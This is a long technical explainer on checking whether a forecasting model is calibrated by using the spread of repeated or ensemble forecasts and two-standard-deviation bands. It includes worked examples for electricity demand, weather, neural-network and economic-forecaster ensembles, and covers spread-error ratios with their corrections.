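# Judging a forecasting model's calibration from the spread of repeated forecasts and two-standard-deviation bands

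## The check step by step

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. The same idea applies to forecasts of a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, next month's inflation or a city's electricity demand at noon. If a forecaster gives a 95% range with each number, about 95 of every 100 outcomes should fall inside their ranges.

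Many forecasting models produce single numbers without a range. A common remedy is to collect several forecasts of the same quantity and use their spread to measure uncertainty. The user takes the mean of the forecasts, draws a band two standard deviations either side of it, and counts how often the outcome falls within the band. The user then treats a share near 95% as evidence that the model is calibrated.

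### Several forecasts of one moment

The forecast origin is the time when a forecaster issues a forecast. The lead time is the time from the origin to the moment being forecast, so a forecast of noon demand issued at 8 a.m. has a lead time of four hours. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, says it is essential to state both, since a model usually makes larger errors at longer lead times.

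An ensemble is a set of $M$ forecasts of the same quantity for the same moment, and each forecast is a member. One way to build an ensemble is to run many forecasts from a single origin. Weather services do this by starting their model repeatedly from slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere. In *Learning to forecast*, Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023) describe giving students on a university forecasting course a 40-member ensemble from the German weather service.

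The other way uses only forecasts that already exist. A grid operator who forecasts the next four hours, every hour, will have forecast noon four times before noon arrives. These are overlapping forecasts, which have successive start times, or origins, and cover overlapping periods. Forecasts for the same moment form a lagged ensemble. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to work by Hoffman and Kalnay in 1983 and uses it to compare weather models, with nine forecasts whose origins are 12 hours apart.

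| | Many forecasts from one origin | One forecast from each of several origins |
|---|---|---|
| Origins for a noon forecast | 11 o'clock | 8, 9, 10 and 11 o'clock |
| Lead times | 1 hour for every member | 4, 3, 2 and 1 hours |
| Why the members differ | Varied starting conditions, random draws or different models | New data at each origin |
| Example | The 40-member German weather ensemble | The nine-member ensembles of Brenowitz and colleagues |

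The arithmetic of the check is the same in both columns, but its interpretation is less reliable in the right-hand column because members with different lead times are not interchangeable. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tells its users that the latest runs are rather more likely to be right because they use newer observations.

### From forecasts to a share of hits

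Write $x_1, \dots, x_M$ for the members and $y$ for the value that someone later observes. The check then goes as follows.

1. Collect the $M$ forecasts of one moment.
2. Compute their mean $\bar{x}$ and their standard deviation around it, which is the spread:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

3. Draw the two-standard-deviation band, from $\bar{x} - 2s$ to $\bar{x} + 2s$.
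4. Wait for the observation. Record a hit if $y$ lies inside the band and a miss if it lies outside.
5. Repeat this for $N$ moments and divide the number of hits by $N$. The result is the coverage.
6. Compare the coverage with the nominal coverage, the share that the band was supposed to contain, here about 95%.

Step 2 divides by $M-1$ because the members always lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so dividing by $M$ would make the variance too small on average.

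For example, a grid operator might forecast noon demand at 8, 9, 10 and 11 o'clock as 103, 99, 101 and 105 units. The mean is 102, and the deviations from it are 1, −3, −1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20. Dividing by 3 gives 6.67, and taking the square root gives a spread of 2.58. The band extends two spreads either side of the mean, from 96.8 to 107.2. Metered demand at noon is 106, which is inside the band, so the operator records a hit.

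That hit is only weak evidence that the model is well calibrated. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely beforehand that the bands have a true coverage of 95% or 70%. A hit is likely in both cases, and favours 95% coverage by a factor of only 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.36. It therefore raises the operator's confidence in 95% coverage from 50% to 58%. A miss would have changed that confidence more, lowering it to 14%, but even a perfectly calibrated 95% band misses one time in twenty. Chatfield considers a firm that forecasts its sales for each month of the coming year, with a separate 95% interval for each. The chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. If the months were independent, it would be 46%. Coverage is the proportion of hits over a long series of bands, so the operator needs a series to estimate it.

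Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, follow the usual reading of a series of forecasts. They describe a model as over-confident if its coverage is below the nominal level and as under-confident if its coverage is much higher. They call coverage "prediction interval coverage probability", a common name in machine learning for the share of hits.

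### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The band in the noon example is meant as a prediction interval, a range for a value not yet observed. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a population mean. Chatfield therefore distinguishes the two terms, though other writers do not. *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets* (2026), for example, uses both names for the same band around electricity prices.

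The loose wording does little harm as long as the arithmetic is right. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of members is a more serious error. The result, $s/\sqrt{M}$, is the standard error of the mean, which measures how precisely $M$ members estimate the average of a very large ensemble of the same kind. In the noon example it is 1.29, so two standard errors give an interval from 99.4 to 104.6, and the observed 106 lies outside. Adding members makes the estimate of the mean more precise, but it does not make demand at noon less variable. With 100 members and the same spread, the interval would shrink to between 101.5 and 102.5, and nearly every observation would fall outside it, however good the model.

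This mistake occurred in a prominent dispute over climate models. In 2007 Douglass, Christy, Pearson and Singer compared the warming of the tropical lower atmosphere in climate models with satellite measurements and concluded that the difference was statistically significant. Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008) re-examined that test in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*. For 1979 to 1999, their 19 models had a mean trend of 0.215 °C per decade, with a standard deviation between models of 0.092. Two satellite datasets gave trends of 0.060 and 0.166.

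Dividing the standard deviation of 0.092 by the square root of 19 gives a standard error of 0.021. The band of two standard errors around the mean runs from 0.173 to 0.257, and both observations fall outside it. The band of two standard deviations runs from 0.031 to 0.399, and both observations fall inside it. Santer and colleagues objected that the standard error shows how well a limited set of models determines their mean trend, and should not be used to judge a single observed trend. They also faulted the earlier test for ignoring the effect of year-to-year climate variability on the observed trends. Once they allowed for it, the difference between the models' mean trend and the observations was no longer significant.

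### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can raise coverage by widening the band. A forecast that noon demand will lie between zero and a million units will always contain the outcome, but it is useless. Statisticians therefore also judge forecasts by their sharpness, which is the narrowness of the forecast distributions. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes sharpness as a property of the forecast alone and calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. Anyone can measure a band's width on the day of issue, but checking calibration requires the observations. According to the paper, the forecaster's aim is the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

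*FARCH* (Chaouch, 2026) compares several kinds of 95% band for half-hourly French electricity demand on 332 days of 2009, when the average load was 55,248 megawatts. One method set the width of its bands from the spread of 500 curves resampled from past days that resembled the current one. These bands were 9,378 megawatts wide on average and contained 74.0% of the observations. Another band, which Chaouch designed to contain a whole day's demand curve at once, was 21,799 megawatts wide on average and contained 97.2%. Comparing the two on width alone would be misleading, because much of the first method's sharpness came from understating the uncertainty.

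Conversely, a forecast can have good coverage but give little information. *$t_0$* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose forecasting model, points out that a model is calibrated even if it ignores current information and always issues the long-run distribution of the series. Bracher and colleagues used such a model as a benchmark for the German stock index. It took its intervals from the returns of the previous 1,000 days, whatever the state of the market, and its coverage was generally satisfactory. Readers need the average interval width as well as the coverage to tell such a forecast from a skilful one.

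### What the check takes for granted

Treating coverage near 95% as proof of calibration, or much lower coverage as proof against it, requires three assumptions: the spread represents the error the forecast could make, two standard deviations correspond to 95%, and the hits provide enough independent evidence.

Chatfield's standard formula for a prediction interval shows where the assumption about the spread enters. For a forecast $\hat{x}$ with error $e$, the interval is

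$$\hat{x} \pm z\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where $z$ is about 1.96 for a 95% interval. The quantity under the root is the variance of the forecast error, the difference between forecast and observation. The check puts the variance of the forecasts around their own mean in its place. The exchange is legitimate if the observation behaves like one more member of the ensemble. *Toward Principled Generative Data Assimilation of Turbulent Flows from Sparse Observations* (2026) gives the reasoning: if the members are a sample from the correct distribution, the truth is another draw from it, and the expected coverage equals the nominal level. Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees this. If all four noon forecasts overlook a public holiday, they can agree to within a few units and still be 20 units too high. ECMWF's *Ensemble mean and ensemble spread* advises users that a larger spread means a larger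 expected error of the mean, but only on average, and for an ensemble that its makers designed to have this property.

The 95% figure comes from the normal distribution, which has 95.4% of its probability within two standard deviations of the mean. Using it means assuming that errors are normally distributed, that forecasts are right on average, and that the mean and standard deviation are known. Chatfield warns that lopsided errors and occasional very large ones are common departures from normality, and four forecasts give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. In favourable conditions the figure can still be accurate. In *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets*, bands of 1.96 forecast standard deviations contained 94.7% of the observations on average across the hours of the day. However, those standard deviations came from a model of how variable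 prices are, so the result supports the step from two standard deviations to 95% but does not show whether disagreement between forecasts is a good substitute for error.

The course that Bracher and colleagues ran had 13 weeks of weather forecasts. With 13 observations, each hit or miss changes the coverage by 7.7 percentage points. Coverage of exactly 95% is impossible, because 12 hits make 92.3% and 13 make 100%. They therefore interpreted their coverage figures only broadly. A sample this small can still reveal a gross failure. The 95% intervals from the unadjusted weather ensemble contained the wind speed two days ahead in only 6 of 13 weeks, and Bracher and colleagues judged the wind forecasts over-confident at every lead time.

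In an hourly series of forecasts made up to four hours ahead, neighboring cases overlap. The bands for noon and one o'clock both include forecasts made at 9, 10 and 11, so an unexpected change after 11 can put both observations outside their bands. Those two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two independent misses. Weekly forecasts made a few days ahead avoid this overlap because they leave a gap between cases.

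## What the spread measures in different kinds of ensemble

An ensemble's spread reflects only what the forecaster allowed to vary, so how well it measures forecast error depends on why the members differ. An error that all members share shifts their mean and leaves the spread unchanged.

### The law of total variance

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, shows what can go missing. Suppose someone picks a member at random and then draws an outcome $Y$ from that member's forecast distribution. Write $\theta$ for the member picked. Then

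$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \theta]\right)$$

The variance of the outcome equals the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their means. A member's own variance is the uncertainty that would remain if that member were exactly right. The variance of the means measures how much the members disagree about the best estimate.

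Some ensembles consist of best estimates, such as economists' single figures for next year's inflation, and their spread measures only disagreement between members. Others consist of possible outcomes, such as simulated days of weather, and their spread includes both disagreement and the uncertainty within each forecast. The formula for the spread is the same in both cases, so a user has to know whether the members are estimates or outcomes to interpret it. Neither kind of spread includes an error that all members share.

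| Members | What differs between them | What their spread leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one weather model from perturbed starting states | The estimate of the current atmosphere | Errors in the model |
| Sample paths from a probabilistic model | The random shocks in each simulated future | Doubt about the model's parameters and form |
| One network retrained with different random seeds | Initial weights and the order of the training data | Noise in the outcome, the choice of training data, errors common to all runs |
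| A panel of forecasters | Information, methods and judgement | Shocks that nobody foresees, shared mistakes |

### Weather models started from perturbed states

If a weather service varies only the starting state of its model, the spread shows how far uncertainty about that state grows during the forecast. A mistake in how the model handles clouds affects every run, so weather services also vary the model itself.

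Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured the two contributions in a system made of neural networks. One network turns raw observations into an estimate of the current atmosphere, and another moves that estimate forward a day at a time. They added random noise to the first network and applied dropout to the second, switching off a small random share of its units at each step. Seven noise draws with seven dropout runs each gave 49 members.

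The law of total variance applies directly to this design. The variance among runs that share a starting state measures the dropout contribution. The variance of the seven group means, minus the noise that remains after averaging only seven runs per group, measures the starting-state contribution.

The starting state accounted for 13% of the variance one day ahead and 4% ten days ahead. The spread of the full ensemble was 1.03 times the typical error of its mean after one day and 0.93 times after ten. The spread from the starting state alone was 0.37 times that error after one day and 0.20 times after ten. If errors were normal, two-standard-deviation bands based on this smaller spread would contain about 54% of observations after one day and 31% after ten.

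These shares describe only one system. In conventional ensembles, most of the first-day uncertainty comes from the starting state, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that their noise understates this contribution. When they trained the second network on starting states without noise, as a control, the first-day share rose from 14% to 25%.

They also withheld data from the most influential satellite instrument. The variance due to the starting state rose by 66% to 84% over the first four days, but the total variance changed by no more than 4%, so a user who watched only the total spread would hardly have noticed the loss.

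### Sample paths from a probabilistic model

A probabilistic model describes the random variation in a series as well as its expected course, so a forecaster can use it to simulate many possible futures, called sample paths. The spread of these paths includes the noise that a set of best estimates lacks, so they are better suited to checking calibration.

However, the spread of the paths usually leaves out error in the model itself. Suppose a grid operator simulates demand four hours ahead by adding an independent random change each hour, with a standard deviation of 2 units. The four changes have a combined variance of 16, so the paths have a spread of 4 and the band extends 8 units either side of their mean. Suppose the operator also estimated the hourly trend from limited data, with a standard error of 1 unit per hour. Over four hours, the error in the trend has a standard deviation of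 4 units, which adds another 16 to the variance. The forecast error then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, and the band contains about 84% of outcomes on average.

A million paths would give the same band, because they would all use the same trend. The operator can include the missing variance by drawing a new trend for each path from a distribution that reflects the standard error. The operator can also increase the random changes until the spread matches past errors. Almeida and colleagues point out that an ensemble with a single source of noise can reach the right total spread this way but cannot show why a forecast is uncertain.

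### One network retrained with different seeds

The random seed determines a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Training the same network on the same data with a new seed gives somewhat different forecasts, and many developers use the spread of these forecasts as a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose the mean of a set of retrained networks is the best possible forecast of noon demand. The networks' forecasts have a spread of 0.3 units, while actual demand varies around the mean with a standard deviation of 2 units. The two-standard-deviation band then extends 0.6 units either side of the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations of actual demand. If demand is normally distributed, it falls within the band about 24% of the time. About three days in four would count as misses, even though no forecaster could improve on the mean. Training more networks would make the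 estimate of the spread more precise but leave the coverage at 24%.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found a failure of similar size in real data. They trained five networks to predict the release years of songs and used the spread to draw 80% intervals, which contained only 20% of the observations. If the errors were normally distributed, the spread was about one fifth of the typical error, and a two-standard-deviation band would have contained about 31% of the observations.

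Their remedy, the deep ensemble, has each network $m$ predict a variance $\sigma_m^2$ as well as a mean $\mu_m$. Training maximises the probability that the network gives to the observed values, which penalises variances that are too small or too large for the errors. The ensemble's forecast has mean $\mu_*$, the average of the $\mu_m$, and variance

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

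By the law of total variance, the ensemble's variance is the average noise variance its networks predict plus the variance of their mean forecasts. In the demand example, if the networks predicted the noise correctly, the total would be 4 + 0.09 = 4.09, giving a standard deviation of 2.02. The two-standard-deviation band would extend 4.04 units either side of the mean and contain about 96% of observations.

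Most of the improvement comes from having the networks predict the noise. On a power-plant dataset, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored forecasts by the negative logarithm of the probability density they gave to the outcome, so lower scores are better. Five networks whose bands were calculated from their spread scored 35.8. A single network that predicted its own variance scored 2.82, and five such networks scored 2.79. The typical error was about the same in all three cases.

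Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that deep ensembles miss some variation because all the networks learn from the same dataset. Another dataset from the same source would have produced different forecasts, and changing the seed does not reveal that variation. To measure it, they simulated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all these networks was larger than the disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble of ten.

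Results in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) suggest that this omission is often modest. Jain and Bates imitated new datasets by randomly reweighting the training examples, then trained networks with several seeds on each version. In their classification tests, the seeds accounted for most of the uncertainty about the model. But reweighting cannot add examples that the original dataset lacked, and Jiménez and colleagues found in regression tests that ensembles trained on resampled data still understated the variance.

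Errors that all the networks share are harder to deal with. In another test, Jiménez and colleagues used a curve that varied rapidly in a region where the data had almost no noise. The networks all missed its shape there in much the same way, so their disagreement was low. Training treated the resulting errors as noise, which made the predicted noise variance too large. This would mislead a developer who wants to know whether more data would help. It does less harm to a prediction band, which combines disagreement and noise variance, because the excess noise variance makes some allowance for the shared error. That allowance is adequate only if errors on new data resemble those in training.

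*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the avoidable error of language models into a part that disappears when several models pool their predictions and a part that remains. Disagreement between the models measures only the first part, even when the models are large. In one family of models that differed only in their seeds, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error but never all of it. Models that shared more of their training before they separated also disagreed less, so an ensemble made by retraining only the last stage has a smaller spread for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

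### A solar forecast retrained 100 times

Peter, Hansen and Moradi Rekabdarkolaee (2026), in *RATSIFT*, used retraining to draw bands around forecasts of solar irradiance, the power of the sunlight reaching a surface. Their network forecasts a full day at a Dallas weather station in 288 five-minute steps. They trained four versions with different input time resolutions on data from May and June 2024 and tested them on 30 June. They then retrained each version 100 times with the same settings but new random choices, and drew two kinds of bounds.

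For one kind of ensemble, the 100 runs were ranked by error, and the plot shows the forecasts of the 3rd-best and 97th-best. Each curve is one run's complete forecast, so the two curves do not mark the range that contains most of the runs at each moment. They can cross, and at a given time, such as noon, both could lie above nearly all the other runs.

The other kind is a two-standard-deviation band around the forecast of the best model. At each time $t$, with $\hat{y}_{r,t}$ for the forecast of run $r$, they computed

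$$s_t^2 = \frac{1}{99}\sum_{r=1}^{100}\left(\hat{y}_{r,t}-\hat{y}_{\mathrm{best},t}\right)^2$$

The deviations here are taken from the best model's forecast, not from the mean of the runs, so $s_t^2$ equals the squared spread plus 100/99 times the squared distance between that mean and the best model's forecast. The band therefore widens wherever the best model's forecast differs from that of a typical run, even if the runs are close together.

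Both kinds of bounds show how much the forecast depends on chance in training, which Peter and colleagues say is why they retrained the networks. They also call the bounds prediction intervals and the uncertainty estimates reliable, but their design supports neither description. The networks were trained to minimise squared error and do not predict noise variance, so the bounds omit variation from passing clouds that cannot be inferred from the input data. Peter and colleagues judge the bands by their shape and do not report their coverage.

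At night, by contrast, the bands were too wide in two of the four versions. Irradiance is then zero, but these bands fluctuated during the night and early morning, and their lower limits sometimes fell below zero. Peter and colleagues attribute this to randomness in retraining. Narrower bands also did not go with smaller errors. The versions with input every 30 and 60 minutes had narrower bands than the version with input every 15 minutes, but slightly larger root-mean-square errors (29.5 and 30.2 watts per square metre, against 28.8). These differences are small and come from a single day. The bands did widen around midday, when irradiance varied most, so the spread may still indicate which hours are hardest to forecast.

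Counting how many observations fall inside the band on 30 June would not show whether it is calibrated, because the researchers used that day to select the models. For each version, they searched about 1,000 candidates and kept the one with the smallest error on that day. A fair check would add a predicted noise variance to the band and count the observations that fall inside it on days not used for selection.

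### Panels of forecasters

The same problem arises in surveys of economic forecasters. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used an American survey that asked forecasters for both single figures and probabilities of different outcomes. They distinguished consensus, the agreement between the single figures, from uncertainty, the width of the forecasters' own probability distributions. If ten forecasters all expect 2% inflation but each considers 1% or 3% quite possible, the panel has no spread even though every member is uncertain.

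Zarnowitz and Lambros found that the standard deviation across forecasters' point forecasts of inflation and national output growth was generally smaller than the average standard deviation of the forecasters' own probability distributions. Disagreement among forecasters therefore tended to understate uncertainty, particularly at short horizons.

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain the gap by dividing each forecaster's error into a shock common to everyone and an individual part. For forecaster $i$ with forecast $x_i$, write

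$$y - x_i = \lambda + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the common shock, such as an unexpected jump in oil prices. The distance between one forecast and the panel mean is then

$$x_i - \bar{x} = -(\varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

The common shock cancels out of the disagreement between forecasters. If the common and individual parts of a forecaster's error are independent, the error has variance $\sigma_\lambda^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, but disagreement measures only $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Lahiri and Sheng conclude that uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect in future common shocks. Disagreement is therefore a better substitute for uncertainty in stable times, when common shocks are small. Its reliability also depends on the horizon, because a longer horizon leaves time for more common shocks but also gives forecasters more to disagree about.

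A band based only on forecasters' single figures leaves out the uncertainty in each forecaster's own distribution. The European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters shows how much that uncertainty can vary. It collects probabilities as well as single figures, so economists can measure disagreement and individual uncertainty separately. Binder, McElroy and Sheng do this for horizons of one to five years in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*. In *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, Vansteenberghe (2026) analysed the survey from 1999 to 2026 and found that the average variance of the forecasters' own distributions was flat while they expected inflation below the bank's 2% target. Above the target, it rose by 0.86 squared percentage points for each extra percentage point of expected inflation.

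Multiplying the spread by a constant would solve this only if disagreement were proportional to individual uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng's analysis gives no reason to expect that, because forecasters can start to expect larger common shocks without disagreeing more. Adding the forecasters' own variances to their disagreement avoids this problem, just as adding predicted noise does for networks. But those variances are the forecasters' own estimates, so the band would still be too narrow if the forecasters were over-confident.

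Disagreement between forecasters can fall while uncertainty rises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) derives this result in a theoretical model of forecasters with outdated information. As their information ages, their forecasts all move towards the long-run average, and so towards each other. For example, suppose two forecasters estimate the current value of a series that has a long-run standard deviation of 1 and keeps 80% of its deviation from average each month, apart from new shocks. One forecaster's data are a month older than the other's. When their data are one and two months old, the difference between their forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.48, and the better-informed forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.60. When their data are six and seven months old, those standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.97.

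## Comparing the average spread with the error of the mean

A band built from the spread can contain the intended share of observations only if the spread matches the size of the errors. Forecasters can check this without counting how many observations fall inside the band, by comparing the average spread of many ensembles with the typical error of their means. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) say in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* that weather centres often rely on this comparison alone to tune and monitor their ensembles.

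The comparison assumes that the observation behaves like one more ensemble member. In statistical terms, it assumes that the observation and the forecasts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If four forecasts of noon demand and the metered value are exchangeable, someone who saw the five unlabeled numbers every day could do no better than guess which one came from the meter.

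### Why the error should slightly exceed the spread

Suppose that the $M$ members and the observation are exchangeable. Any two of these $M+1$ values then have the same expected squared difference, whether both are members or one is the observation. Call it $D$:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(x_i-x_j)^2\right] = \mathrm{E}\left[(y-x_i)^2\right] = D$$

The variance of an ensemble, $s^2$, equals half the average squared difference between pairs of members. The noon forecasts of 103, 99, 101 and 105 form six pairs, with squared differences of 16, 4, 4, 4, 36 and 16. Their average is 13.33, and half of that is 6.67, the variance found earlier. Since each pair has an expected squared difference of $D$,

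$$\mathrm{E}[s^2] = \frac{D}{2}$$

The next step connects the observation to the ensemble mean. The average squared distance from the observation to the members has two parts, the squared error of the mean and the scatter of the members around the mean:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y-x_i)^2 = (y-\bar{x})^2 + \frac{M-1}{M}s^2$$

In the noon example, the four forecasts differed from the demand of 106 by 3, 7, 5 and 1 units. The squares of these errors average 21, which is the squared error of the mean forecast (16) plus three quarters of the forecasts' sample variance (0.75 × 6.67 = 5).

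The left-hand side has expected value $D$, which is twice $\mathrm{E}[s^2]$. Moving the scatter term to the other side gives the central result:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right] = 2\,\mathrm{E}[s^2] - \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{E}[s^2] = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\mathrm{E}[s^2]$$

The factor is $1 + 1/M$. The 1 represents the variation of the observation around the centre of the forecast distribution, and the $1/M$ represents the error in estimating that centre from only $M$ members. The expected squared error is 25% larger than the expected variance with four members and 2% larger with 50.

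Leutbecher and Palmer published this relationship in 2008 for independent draws. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024) restate that version in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*. It assumes that the members and the truth in each case are independent draws from one distribution, which can change from case to case. Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that exchangeability is enough. This weaker condition suits a long series of forecasts because members and observations rise and fall together across the series. For example, the demand forecasts and the metered demand all tend to be high on cold days.

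The result applies to averages over many cases. In the noon example, the squared error was 16, about twice the 8.3 that the formula gives for a variance of 6.67, but a single error of that size is not unusual.

### Computing the ratio

For $N$ cases, the spread-error ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{M+1}{M}\cdot\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{N}s_t^2}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t-\bar{x}_t)^2}}$$

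The spread-skill ratio, as many papers call it, is the ensemble's average spread divided by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. The target is 1. An ensemble with a ratio below 1 is underdispersed, meaning its spread is too small for its errors, and one with a ratio above 1 is overdispersed.

The formula averages the variances and then takes the square root. Averaging the standard deviations gives a smaller number. Suppose a perfect, very large ensemble has a spread of 1 on half of all days and 3 on the other half. Its mean squared error and average variance are both 5, the average of 1 and 9, so the square root of each is 2.24. The average standard deviation is only 2. Using it would give a spread-to-error ratio of 0.89 and make the ensemble look underdispersed. Small ensembles have this problem even if the uncertainty never changes. For example, the standard deviation of four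 normal draws is on average 8% below the true value, although their variance is correct on average.

The correction for ensemble size depends on the divisor used to compute the variance. Dirkson and Buehner divide the sum of squares by $M-1$ and multiply the variance by $(M+1)/M$. Roberts and Leutbecher divide by $M$ and multiply by $(M+1)/(M-1)$. The results are identical, because dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$ multiplies the variance by $(M-1)/M$, and the second correction is $M/(M-1)$ times the first. Taking the divisor from one paper and the correction from the other, or leaving the correction out, gives a wrong result. The table gives the ratio that a perfect ensemble would appear to have without any correction.

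| Members | Variance with divisor $M-1$ | Variance with divisor $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The correction matters most when comparing ensembles of different sizes. Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 3-member and 50-member ensembles on two extreme rainstorms in Switzerland. They used divisor $M$ with the matching factor, so the smaller ensemble was not penalized for its size alone.

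However, the correction also assumes that the members are typical draws. Lima and colleagues could run their physical model only three times, so they started the runs from the three members of a 50-member ensemble that had the lowest, middle and highest average rainfall, to make the spread as large as possible. The lowest and highest of 50 normal draws lie on average about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. Three members selected this way have more than twice the spread of three random ones, at least in the quantity used to select them, and a factor based on $M$ cannot correct for this.

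### Errors in the observations

The derivation treats $y$ as the true value, but measurements from thermometers, rain gauges and radars contain errors. If those errors average zero and are independent of the forecasts and the truth, they add their variance, $\sigma_o^2$, to the mean squared error. Dirkson and Buehner therefore subtract $\sigma_o^2$ from the mean squared error before comparing it with the spread.

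Suppose a large, perfect ensemble of temperature forecasts has a spread of 1 °C, and the station measurements have an error of 0.5 °C. The root-mean-square difference between the ensemble mean and the measurements is √1.25, or about 1.12 °C, so the ratio of spread to error, uncorrected for measurement error, is 0.89. At a shorter lead time, when the spread is only 0.5 °C, the same measurement error lowers the ratio to 0.71. Without the correction, an ensemble can therefore look most underdispersed at the shortest lead times, when its forecasts are most accurate. An analyst who assumes too large a measurement error hides real underdispersion.

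Subtracting $\sigma_o^2$ tests whether the ensemble represents uncertainty about the true temperature. A band meant to contain measured temperatures should include this variance as well, so its standard deviation should be $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma_o^2}$.

### Mean bias

If a forecast is too low on average, the square of that bias adds to its mean squared error. The spread does not change, so the bias looks like underdispersion. For example, if a perfect ensemble has a spread of 1 °C and every member is lowered by 0.75 °C, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.56 °C² and the ratio of spread to root-mean-square error falls to 0.80. The right correction is to add 0.75 °C to every member.

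A forecaster who widens the ensemble to offset a bias can reach a ratio of spread to error of 1 and still have a poor forecast. Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts by a 50-member ensemble with a mean bias of −0.30, on a scale where the truth has a standard deviation of 1. They made the members just variable enough to offset the squared bias of 0.09. The average spread then matched the error, but their parameters imply that removing the bias would raise the ratio to about 1.6.

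An analyst can separate the two problems by computing the average error at each location, reporting it as the bias, and subtracting its square from the mean squared error. The subtraction has to come before any averaging over locations, because errors of 2 °C too warm in the mountains and 2 °C too cold on the coast would cancel in the average. The method also assumes the bias is steady over the period.

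Estimating the bias from a short record introduces its own error. Seasonal forecasters usually express each forecast as a difference from the model's average over past years, and each observation as a difference from the observed average. Roberts and Leutbecher show that the ratio of spread to error then depends on whether those averages include the year under test. With $N$ years, including it multiplies the mean squared error by $(N-1)/N$, because each year pulls the averages towards itself. Leaving it out multiplies the mean squared error by $N/(N-1)$. For a perfect ensemble and five years of forecasts, the ratio is 1.12 if the year is included and 0.89 if it is left out. Multiplying the mean squared error by the inverse factor corrects the ratio in both cases, provided that the years are independent.

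### Why spread predicts single errors poorly

A ratio of 1 means that the spread is right on average. Users often also want the spread to be large on the days when the forecast turns out badly. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) and Hopson (2014), among others, studied how closely spread and error are related. The obvious measure is the correlation between them, but it is low even for a perfect ensemble.

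The spread gives the standard deviation of the error, but each day provides only one draw from the error distribution. Suppose the errors are normal, the spread is 1 unit on Monday and 2 units on Tuesday, and both spreads are correct. Monday's error will still be larger in magnitude than Tuesday's about 30% of the time.

A short calculation shows how far this limits the correlation. Write the error of a perfect, very large ensemble as $e = sz$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $s$. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the spread from day to day, divided by its average. Because the mean of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the correlation between the spread and the size of the error is

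$$\mathrm{corr}(s,|e|) = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;c}{\sqrt{1+c^2-2/\pi}}$$

If the spread typically varies by 25% of its average, the correlation is 0.31. If it varies by 50%, the correlation is 0.51. However much the spread varies, the correlation cannot exceed 0.80. If the uncertainty is the same every day, the correlation is zero, even though nothing is wrong with the ensemble. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the spread is uninformative or that the uncertainty varied little.

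Small ensembles lower the correlation further because their spread is a noisy estimate of the true uncertainty. With four members and normally distributed forecasts, the standard deviation of the spread from case to case is about 42% of its average, even if the true uncertainty is constant.

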